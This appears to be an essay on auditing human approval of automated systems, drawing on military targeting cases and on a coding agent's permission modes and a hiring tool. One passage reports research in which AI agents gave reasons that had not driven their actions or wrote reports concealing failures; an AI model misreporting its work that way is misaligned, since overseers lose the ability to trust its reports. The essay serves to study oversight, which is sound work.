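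A similar claim can easily be made about hiring. Someone who thinks employers should never score people on their predicted performance has reason to fear that a well-designed sign-off will make the practice respectable. The claim has less force against the coding agent, because hardly anyone objects to automated debugging as such. In both cases, the claim needs a separate argument that the underlying practice is wrong, and studying the approval step won't provide that argument.

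### Objections and replies

Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, thinks that people in the debate look for control in the wrong place. In a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018), she observed that discussions of meaningful human control usually have a narrow focus. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) complained that the idea was widely accepted although nobody knew what it meant in practice, and compared it with how militaries operate. By the time a pilot releases a bomb, other people have usually set the objectives, studied the target, given legal advice and chosen the weapon. The pilot may therefore have rather little control over an operation that people together control quite closely. Ekelhof concluded that meaningful human control is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing the human role.

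Some defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" reply that they never meant only the last person in the chain. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, a researcher who co-wrote early papers on the term describes human control as "the set of structures humans create to manage the conduct of war". The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator "a latecomer" and treats control as a requirement on the weapon's design and development.

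On this reading, Ekelhof strengthens the STS description, and her objection applies only to people who concentrate on the final click. But if control is spread throughout the process, as in her account, an organisation can always point to some earlier meeting where humans made the decision, even if nobody ever looked at the particular case. Article 36's original demand for control over *individual* attacks guards against this. A description of an arrangement should therefore record where, if anywhere, a person considers a single command or a single applicant.

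Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argued that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons relies on comparing them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, is immune to negative emotions and reliably does what he means to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists, least of all in combat. The criticism also applies fairly easily to civilian life, because managers were biased long before they had ranking tools.

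Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answered that no criticism they knew of depends on humans being good in war. They argue that the laws of war developed around flawed people and assume someone who understands what killing means. They also accused Heller of comparing real soldiers with an imagined machine. His evidence for machine vision included a 94.78% accuracy figure from a company's own material and a figure of "nearly 95%" certainty from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. This part of their answer is convincing, and anyone who buys a ranking tool should be equally wary of the vendor's accuracy figures.

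Marta Bo, an international lawyer, rejects the framing of humans versus machines in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). Many states intend to combine people with AI, so she argues that the pertinent question is how they configure these teams and what follows. Human errors in such teams are increasingly difficult to separate from machine errors. She adds that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is no benchmark for comparing humans with machines.

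Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that teams need study but denies that this settles anything. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. He also considers it an empirical question whether a decision aid helps or hampers its user. Automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, and when the machine is right, the problem is more likely to be a person who distrusts it for no reason. He therefore wants humans in the loop only when we can't trust the weapon.

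Heller is right that the comparison is empirical, and he puts the burden of proof in the right place, but his closing rule is too simple for approval gates. If a tool is right nineteen times in twenty, we can mostly trust it, and an approver adds something only if she can pick out the one case in twenty it gets wrong. That depends on what the arrangement gives her, so even a strict consequentialist has to return to Bo's question. Heller also relies on the laws of war depending mostly on visible facts, such as a uniform or raised hands. A good warehouse supervisor has no such visible sign, so in hiring it is hard even to tell when the tool was right.

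Finally, Williams (2021) argues in *Locating LAWS*, a study of the debate on lethal autonomous weapon systems, that the phrase "meaningful human control" assumes the human is an idealised, rational, masculine and Western individual. He says that both supporters and opponents of the weapons make this assumption. This assumption leaves out the people most likely to live where armies will deploy the weapons, many of whom have already lived under drones.

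Williams shows that these communities' perspectives are missing but doesn't say how they would change the standard. He is open about this, since he is proposing research and thinks experts should follow these communities instead of leading them. In hiring, it is fairly easy to see what difference a missing perspective makes. An applicant knows things about her own file that neither the tool nor the manager does, for instance that she spent an unexplained two-year gap running her father's shop. A description that covers only the people with access to the screen would leave her out.

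### Drawing the map

Most policies for AI-enabled weapons rely on human control to limit risk. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that humans can exert such control in various ways, and that policies need a careful taxonomy of these before anyone can act on them. For a civilian approval step, the STS argument suggests a short list of questions:

- Who sets the goal?
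- Who defines the categories into which the system sorts people or actions?
- Who sets the thresholds at which it acts, stops or asks?
- Who chooses the defaults, meaning what happens if nobody intervenes?
- Who or what selects the cases and the information that reach the approver?
- Who can change any of these settings, and who finds out when they do?

Tracing backwards from one outcome, such as a particular rejected applicant or command, works best. Settings files, contracts, version histories and logs are better evidence of who made a decision than an organisation chart, which shows who was supposed to make it. For each answer, the auditor should note a name or role, a date, and whether the approver could see the choice when approving. The auditor should also note who bears the consequences and whether those people can correct anything.

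A description of the whole arrangement has no obvious stopping point. The choices behind a ranking tool go back through its training data to the hiring habits of people outside both companies, so any description leaves something out. A workable place to stop is where changing an earlier choice would no longer affect what reaches the approver or what happens to the person concerned. A choice that does matter still belongs in the description even if nobody in either company can change it, because the buyer learns something about the product from it.

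#### The coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent that the AI company Anthropic sells, is a real product that can stand in for the developer's agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude Code's permissions work and includes figures on how people had set them.

The developer sets the overall goal when she asks why the shop charges some customers twice. The agent breaks this goal into steps, and may itself have chosen a step like "rebuild the test database". When she sees a command, she is judging a way to carry out a step she didn't choose.

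In Claude Code's auto mode, a program called a classifier reviews each action in place of the user and either allows or blocks it. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic defines most of the categories and thresholds.

Anthropic also chooses the default mode, and changed it so that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode unless someone has set a different default. If a developer on one of these plans still sees a prompt before ordinary commands, she or her administrator probably asked for it. Auto mode was optional at first for large organisations, and Anthropic planned to make it their default later.

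Which commands the approver is asked about depends heavily on rules she may have written herself. A user can tell Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands by writing an allow-rule. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every shell command outright. Another 43% allowed anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers this essentially equivalent, and a Python script can delete a database too. The wording doesn't make clear whether these two shares are of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

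In the same data, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

These figures come from a company explaining why it was replacing manual approval, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look bad. But they are counts of settings and sessions, which are harder to get wrong than people's reports of their own habits. They don't show that all these users were careless. An allow-rule for listing files is a sensible decision made once instead of a hundred times, and some of the sessions without checks may have run on isolated machines with nothing valuable to destroy. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, and the default has since changed, so the June figures no longer describe the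 current arrangement.

Even so, they undermine a common kind of assurance. A company that says "our coding agent asks before it runs commands" may be right about the product but wrong about how its own developers run it. An auditor needs to see the settings file and the mode in which each session started, not just a screenshot of the approval prompt.

Several parties can change the settings. The developer can switch modes mid-session with a keyboard shortcut. Her administrator can set a default for the whole organisation, turn auto mode off, or add to the list of actions the classifier must never allow. If the classifier blocks one of those actions, the developer can still leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic can change the classifier. In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. The rule stays in the file and takes effect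 again when the developer switches to another mode.

Suppose a Python script contains the command that wipes the shop's database, and last spring the developer, tired of being interrupted, allowed everything that runs through Python. In manual mode the script runs without showing her an approval box, but in auto mode it goes to the classifier, so here she has more protection in the mode that asks her less often. If the script wipes the database, the shop's customers lose their records, though they had no part in any of these decisions. The log will correctly show that the developer permitted the command, but she did so months earlier and with a different task in mind.

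#### The ranking tool

The hiring case is invented, so the entries below are plausible and nothing more. An auditor would replace them with what she finds.

| Question | Who decides | What this settles before the manager signs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The vendor, with the head of personnel | "Likely to stay two years" stands in for "good supervisor" |
| Categories | The vendor's engineers and the people who labelled old applications | Only warehouse and logistics jobs count as supervisory experience |
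| Thresholds | The vendor; the employer may adjust them | Files below a certain score carry the label "not recommended" |
| Defaults | The vendor | The list opens in order of score, and one signature covers everyone |
| Selection | The tool and the layout of the screen | Twenty names with scores appear; the other 280 are on later pages |
| Changes | The vendor through updates; a personnel administrator through a settings page | The manager can reorder names but can't see or alter the categories |

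The goal is the easiest choice to overlook. Nobody can measure "good supervisor" directly, so somebody picks a substitute from the records, such as whether people stayed in the job. People leave jobs because of childcare, a long commute or a bad manager, so a tool that predicts who will stay may rank applicants partly on these things. The manager sees a score out of a hundred and can reasonably assume it measures ability.

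Targeting categories raise the same difficulty. Bo reports that in current AI-enabled systems, regularly changing one's phone number can help classify a person as a combatant when combined with other indicators. Whoever chose that indicator assumed something about how fighters behave, and an officer who approves a name from the resulting list accepts that assumption, perhaps without knowing it.

The applicant who ran a hospital kitchen for nine years was rejected, although she had managed twelve people, a stockroom and a delivery schedule. The tool gave her no credit for supervisory experience, and she ranked 140th, seven pages in. The manager never saw her application, so she had no chance to disagree with the tool about it. Training the manager to resist automation bias wouldn't have helped this applicant, and neither would a larger "override" button.

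An engineer at the vendor probably had the most influence over the rejection, by choosing the category a couple of years ago with other employers in mind. The applicant could have explained in a sentence why her experience was relevant, but the form had no place for it. The employer's personnel administrator could add catering to the relevant jobs in about a minute, but he has never opened that settings page because the manager signs off every list and no one has complained.

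## Second step: check what the approver can know

Adding catering to the list of relevant jobs would have moved the woman who ran the hospital kitchen up the ranking. But the manager would still have judged her by a number the tool produced, just as the developer judges most commands by what her agent shows her. After mapping the arrangement, an auditor needs to find out whether the approver can learn enough to notice a wrong proposal.

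### Hitting the target and choosing the target

Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. A weapon is accurate if it hits the target that somebody designated. Targeting is accurate if that person designated a legitimate target. Suchman accuses the US military of conflating the two, so that evidence about a weapon's aim is taken as evidence about the choice of target. If the wrong house is on the target list, better guidance only makes the missile more likely to destroy it.

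The nuclear missiles that Donald MacKenzie studied were meant for known military installations, so the argument about accuracy was mostly about aim. In counterterrorism the enemy wears no uniform, and the hard part is deciding who the enemy is. Officials still cited precision. In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, suggested that remotely piloted aircraft let the US distinguish terrorists from innocent civilians at least as well as any earlier weapon had. Suchman contrasts this claim with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. The Bureau identified 52 of them as high-value targets, 190 as children and 534 as civilians. It could classify the remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters of the dead, only as "other". Many of them may have been fighters, but nobody can work out from these figures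 how often the US chose the right person.

Suchman finds a precedent in criticism of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s US plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The software engineer David Parnas and others distinguished verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from showing that the specification fits the world in which the system will operate. Testing a program against its specification can reveal errors in the program, but not in the specification. The ranking tool followed its specification when it gave the kitchen manager no credit, so this kind of test would have found no error.

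A strike on the first day of the Iran war shows how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (2026) describes a precision strike on a neighbouring military complex, possibly based on outdated targeting information. Later reporting supports this. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation which reported that US databases had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years, although walls appear to have separated the school from the base by 2017. The military entered the site, along with other candidates, into Palantir's Maven Smart System,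 which combines intelligence and speeds up targeting. The site came out as a recommended target for the first day, and the missiles apparently hit where planners had aimed them.

A specification can also fit the battlefield without serving the purpose of the war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory.

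Suchman concludes that the problem of recognising a legitimate target has no technological solution. This seems too strong for Minab, where the error was a stale record that newer data could have corrected. Her conclusion is more convincing for the strikes she mainly writes about, in which the US picked out people by their behaviour. Better data can make it more certain that a man fits a profile, but it can't make the profile a good sign that he is a fighter. Hiring has both problems. If an applicant's CV is stale, the employer can ask for a new one, but newer data about the kitchen manager would not have corrected the profile, which defined "supervisory experience" too narrowly.

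### Situational awareness and its critics

The most frequently cited definition of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. As Suchman quotes it, situational awareness means perceiving the elements and events in the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will become of them.

Suppose the developer's agent proposes a command that deletes a database called "shop_test". She perceives the command because it is on her screen. To comprehend it, she has to know that a colleague connected this name to the live shop last week. To project its effects, she has to know whether a recent backup exists and what customers would see while the database was being restored. If the approval box displays only the command, she can perceive it but has to find the other information herself.

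The critics argue that putting more information in the box does not solve the problem, because the approver still sees only what the surrounding apparatus has selected. They object that Endsley's definition assumes a situation that simply exists and that better sensors gradually reveal. Suchman's example is "activity-based intelligence", a method that American agencies promoted for finding enemies who look like everyone else. An executive at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman explained that such enemies become visible through their actions, and that motion is the first sign of activity. So the analysts' question about hostile intent becomes one about activity, then movement, and finally differences between video frames, which software can detect. However long an officer studies the resulting alert, it cannot provide information that the frames did not contain.

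In 2010 US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in the province of Uruzgan. Several scholars have studied the official transcript of the radio and cockpit conversations. In Suchman's summary, Derek Gregory found that a scattered, fragile and noisy network of people tried to make a "positive identification" of a threat to American troops on the ground, and misidentified their target. Gregory argues that live drone video makes distant viewers feel close to their own troops while the other people on the screen remain alien. Nasser Hussain observes that drone operators hear constant talk from colleagues and analysts but no sound from the ground. Lauren Wilcox concludes that sharper vision is unlikely to correct such mistakes when the viewers already feel that the people they see are dangerous.

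The people at Uruzgan made this mistake without an AI system proposing the target, so someone could equally cite the case in favour of automation. The lesson for an approval gate is that adding people to the same feed and the same conversation adds less checking than it seems to. This is also largely true of adding a second manager who looks at the same twenty names and scores.

Jon Lindsay wrote an ethnography of targeting in the special operations task force he belonged to in Iraq's Anbar province. As Suchman reports it, the ethnography portrays the unit's intelligence work as self-referential. The unit favoured raids and had a mandate to produce targets, and its targeting process reinforced its narrow view of the province at the expense of informed dealings with the people who mattered there.

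A ranking tool can produce a similar loop without anyone noticing. The employer hires only from the top of the list, so after a year it has performance records only for people the tool ranked highly. If most of the new supervisors do well, the manager will reasonably trust the tool more. But many of the rejected applicants might have done just as well, and she can't tell from her records. If the vendor then trains the next version on these records, it reinforces the loop.

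### Project Maven in Somalia

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Its initial goal was to detect 38 classes of objects, and people labelled 150,000 images by hand for the initial training data. Suchman asked at the time what would make something an "ISIS pickup truck", since recognising a truck is much easier than recognising whose it is.

In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the journalist Namir Shabibi reports a case that bears on her question. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but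 the people who attacked it were wrong about who was inside.

Shabibi's article is part of a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm. The investigation compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars documented 64 strikes in the first period and 153 in the second, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. About one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians in the first period, and more than one in five did in the second.

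Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes grew 2.4 times. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The change in the share of harmful strikes is uncertain because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so a few incidents that Airwars missed or misclassified could alter it noticeably.

The rules of engagement changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that fewer agencies had to vet an attack, and that US forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of the militant group Al Shabab, even someone who posed no threat to the US. Looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the harm per strike without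 any AI. The "before" period also includes nine months under the looser rules, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones.

The investigation therefore can't show that Maven caused the deaths, as the journalists acknowledge. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which they say makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) makes the more cautious finding that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair criticism of those who make the claim, but it doesn't show that Maven failed to help, because the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without it.

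An employer can avoid the same uncertainty with little effort by recording which applicants the tool ranked, which version it used and what the manager had seen when she signed. Somebody can later use these records to compare decisions made with and without the tool.

### What developers see when they supervise agents

For a coding agent, the two kinds of accuracy are whether a command will do what the agent's description states and whether that is the right thing to do here. A command that deletes payment records older than thirty days might do exactly what the description states and still destroy the evidence of the double charges that the developer asked the agent to investigate.

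For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve used agents daily for work, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never read its reasoning unprompted. They put more effort into planning the task with the agent and reviewing the result.

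During review, several developers relied on the agent's plan to tell them what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that the agent followed the plan. Another developer compared the agent's work with its stated reasons and was satisfied that it "did the right thing based on what it said". That comparison can reveal an agent that contradicts itself, but not one whose work is wrong in a way that matches its stated reasons. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures, so even a match may be misleading.

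Developers also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, but one of them recognized that the tests might not capture everything the product manager or designer wanted. He thought developers could stop reading the code altogether if the tests did, and he wanted people to take full responsibility for making sure of it. Parnas's distinction applies here too, because the tests can verify the code, but somebody still has to judge whether they test for the right things.

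People trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One developer shipped a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log would show a thorough human review. But by his own account he was not qualified to judge Go code, so he could have missed a mistake that any experienced Go programmer would see.

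One participant, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on his understanding of the code when making decisions. Dhanorkar and colleagues also summarise *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. Those developers rarely accepted an agent's first attempt and preferred to steer and edit its output. This is consistent with the interviews, since a developer can steer an agent closely and still rely on its account of what it did.

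Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly delegated small tasks. Agents now work on much longer tasks, so habits may have changed since 2025. The interviews also rely on developers' own accounts of how they check, so they can't show how many errors developers miss.

In a more recent study, *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers as each worked on a real task of their own with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The participants then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agent. The researchers derived seven stages from these sessions: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating reusable instructions. They had first shown the participants an older five-stage model of supervision and told them not to feel bound by it, but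 it may still have influenced the drawings.

The researchers then used the stages to analyse discussions among developers on Reddit. They found that developers had to maintain their understanding of the agent's work at several stages. Developers managed their supervision partly by concentrating effort in planning and handing some of the supervision to other agents. Delegating supervision saves attention, but the developer may then read one agent's account of another agent's work, and either agent can leave out the command that wipes the database.

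### Facts from outside the system

An auditor can test an approval step by asking which facts the approver could obtain from sources other than the system under review.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, applies a similar standard to the agents themselves. It counts an agent's work as verifiable if evidence outside the model's own account can establish whether the work succeeded, followed policy and had important side effects. Asking the same model whether it believes it succeeded doesn't meet this standard.

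To apply the question, the auditor lists what the approver would need to know to reject a bad proposal, then looks for another source for each item.

| What the approver needs to know | What the system offers | Where else she could look |
|---|---|---|
| Which database will this command delete? | The agent's description of the command | The hosting company's control panel |
| Can the shop recover the data? | The agent's statement that a backup exists | The backup itself, or a trial restore |
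| Does the shop still charge people twice? | Tests that the agent wrote and ran | A trial purchase and the payment company's records |
| Has this applicant supervised anyone? | A score and a summary | The application, or a former employer |
| Does the tool overlook good applicants? | The first twenty names | A random sample of the other 280 files |

An approver's evidence can be more or less independent of the agent. The text of a command is better evidence than the agent's description of it, because the text is what will run. But if the command starts a script, the developer has to open the script too. An application is the applicant's own account, and the manager can read it without relying on the score. If she opens only the applications that the tool has flagged as borderline, however, the tool still determines which ones she sees, and she can avoid this by reading a random sample.

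A fact is useful only if it could count against the proposal and the approver can get it before she has to answer. The manager could learn a lot by calling every applicant's last employer, but she can't do that for three hundred people in an afternoon.

The Minab strike shows that an approval step can pass this test and still fail. Torpey reports that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that its outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Independent facts were therefore available, some of them publicly, but apparently nobody who approved the target used them.

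Officials told Bloomberg that some users had expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they thought it would. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not released its own report. If the officials are right, the auditor should also ask what the approver believes the system has checked, and whether the system has in fact checked it.

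### When the system knows more than the approver

One objection is that the system may have better information than any person could gather. Maven detected a vehicle in Syria that the human observers had missed. A coding agent may have read the shop's entire codebase that morning, while the developer last looked at the payment code in March. On this view, having her gather her own facts replaces good evidence with worse.

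According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer models may well have overtaken the analysts. But the figures measure only object recognition, and an analyst or a model can correctly identify a truck without establishing whether it belongs to a farmer.

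Independent information can help even if it is less accurate than the agent's, as long as it is wrong in different cases. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, five of them wrong. The developer has a rough check that is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. On average, it will flag four of the five wrong proposals and 19 of the 95 sound ones. If she refused all 23, she would be wrong far more often than the agent. But if she looks more closely at those 23 and approves the rest, she has a good chance of stopping four of the five errors. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for this check. If the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake, however clear and sincere it is.

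People also know more without any research than the objection assumes. The developer knows that the shop's yearly sale starts at six and that the accountant needs last month's records on Monday. She may never have told the agent either fact. The agent could know far more about software than she does and still be wrong about whether to rebuild the database this afternoon.

The second source can be a program. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some. These features seem worthwhile, but they are only as independent as their sources. A program that rereads the same database won't find remarks that an analyst stored in another one. A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used a similar check, giving the same prompt to two different agents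 and feeling safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but both agents will make the same mistake if the prompt leaves out a fact they need.

Sometimes the approver has no independent information. Another interviewee said that when an agent used a library he didn't know, he usually had to trust the model. Such a developer may approve the code honestly, but his approval is weak evidence that the code is right. The company could learn more from a ten-minute review by a colleague who knows the library.

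## Third step: check the time, the workload and the power to refuse

A ten-minute review by a colleague helps only if the agent waits for ten minutes and the developer can act on what the colleague finds. An approver with good information still needs time to use it, and refusing must not leave her much worse off than approving. For more than forty years, air defence crews have supervised machines that classify targets and fire at them, and their experience shows how approvers lose the time to decide and the freedom to refuse.

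### How thin control became normal in air defence

An air defence system detects aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can shoot them down. At least 89 militaries operate such systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). The paper catalogues the automated and autonomous features of 28 systems and examines failures involving four of them. Three of the four shot down airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. The fourth, the US Army's Patriot, shot down friendly aircraft.

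Bode and Watts found that as militaries delegated more tasks to the machine, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Their remaining work was "minimal but impossibly complex", because they had little to do for most of a shift and then had to judge within moments whether a complicated system had made a mistake. Human control became meaningless in that operators could not deliberate at the speed of the system and had less to control after each new delegation.

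No government announced that this was enough human control. Bode and Hendrik Huelss had already argued, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), that the way states develop and use weapons can create norms, or shared understandings of what is appropriate, before anyone negotiates a rule. Bode and Watts think that decades of practice in air defence have made a reduced human role seem appropriate, and that this undercuts the UN talks meant to set a standard.

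The four failures can't show how often crews fail, because the researchers chose them for being failures. The two researchers, who support a new treaty, are also making an interpretation when they treat common practice as a norm. But an insider who favours automated air defence in some situations has documented the gradual loss of control well for at least one of the systems.

The same drift could happen at an approval gate. A developer allows file listings without a prompt in January, test scripts in March and everything that runs through Python in May. Each step saves time and causes no trouble. By summer she reviews almost none of the agent's actions, although she never decided to stop supervising it, and a new colleague who copies her settings will assume they are normal. This matters for the law too, because the people drafting the delayed European standard for Article 14 may base it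 on current practice and so require only weak human control.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on the Patriot missile system on and off for more than 35 years and led the US Army's research into why it shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system can't fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew are supposed to add information the radar can't detect, apply the rules of engagement and abort the missile in flight if necessary.

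The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and in a nuclear war a false alarm would have mattered little. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where the software is more likely to misclassify what it detects. When the army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each engagement. The army was pleased with the results and began to rely on the automatic mode. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

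The training consisted largely of what an army inquiry later criticised as "rote drills". Crews qualified by carrying out procedures correctly and got little practice in judging whether the system was wrong. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper that the army was heading for trouble. A technical specialist on the inquiry told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

In the first incident, the system classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired at it in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

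This was in effect an improvised approval gate, and it failed its first serious test. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 instead.

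The director had given consent without knowing it. A developer can do the same by approving a command labelled "prepare migration" when an earlier allow-rule lets the migration run as soon as the preparation finishes. An auditor should therefore ask approvers what they think happens after they press "allow", and compare their answers with what actually happens.

Hawley doesn't give the length of either engagement in seconds. He comes closest when he quotes an email from Major General Michael Vane, who asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew that has only been watching needs part of that minute to work out what is happening before it can judge whether to intervene.

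US policy required "positive human control" over such systems throughout. In Hawley's experience, officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting that requirement. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Since 2003 the army has taught crews to question the system's classifications and has added oversight of the decision to fire, but by 2017 it had not lengthened their training much.

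### Twenty seconds a target

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to six Israeli intelligence officers he interviewed who had served in the war. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". The check was mostly to make sure that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

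The Israeli army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it is lawful to attack. The two accounts contradict each other on what the system did, but both could be right about the review, since the army described what analysts were required to do and the officers described what they had done. The officers' testimony is anonymous, so it is evidence of how some officers worked, not of how the whole army did.

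If the officer's account is accurate, lack of time does little to explain why his reviews were so short. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He may have had other duties, but someone with a whole shift could have spent several minutes on each name if anyone had wanted him to. More time would not have helped much with that check either, because confirming that a target is male can catch a woman selected by mistake but not the wrong man.

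### Tempo and the Minab school strike

By the 2026 Iran war, Maven did much more than recognise objects in video. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it at a Palantir conference on 12 March, two weeks into the war. He said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated attack plans, including which munitions to use.

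Speed was a large part of the appeal. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes planners who click, drag and drop to do in minutes what used to take hours or days. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a claim that AI could reduce such work to seconds.

It is much less clear whether this speed contributed to the missile strike on the school in Minab. By March, a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault, an unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026). In September, a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The mission also found that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the US had acted recklessly (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It was applying a legal standard to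 how the target was verified, which it could do without settling what any software had done. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

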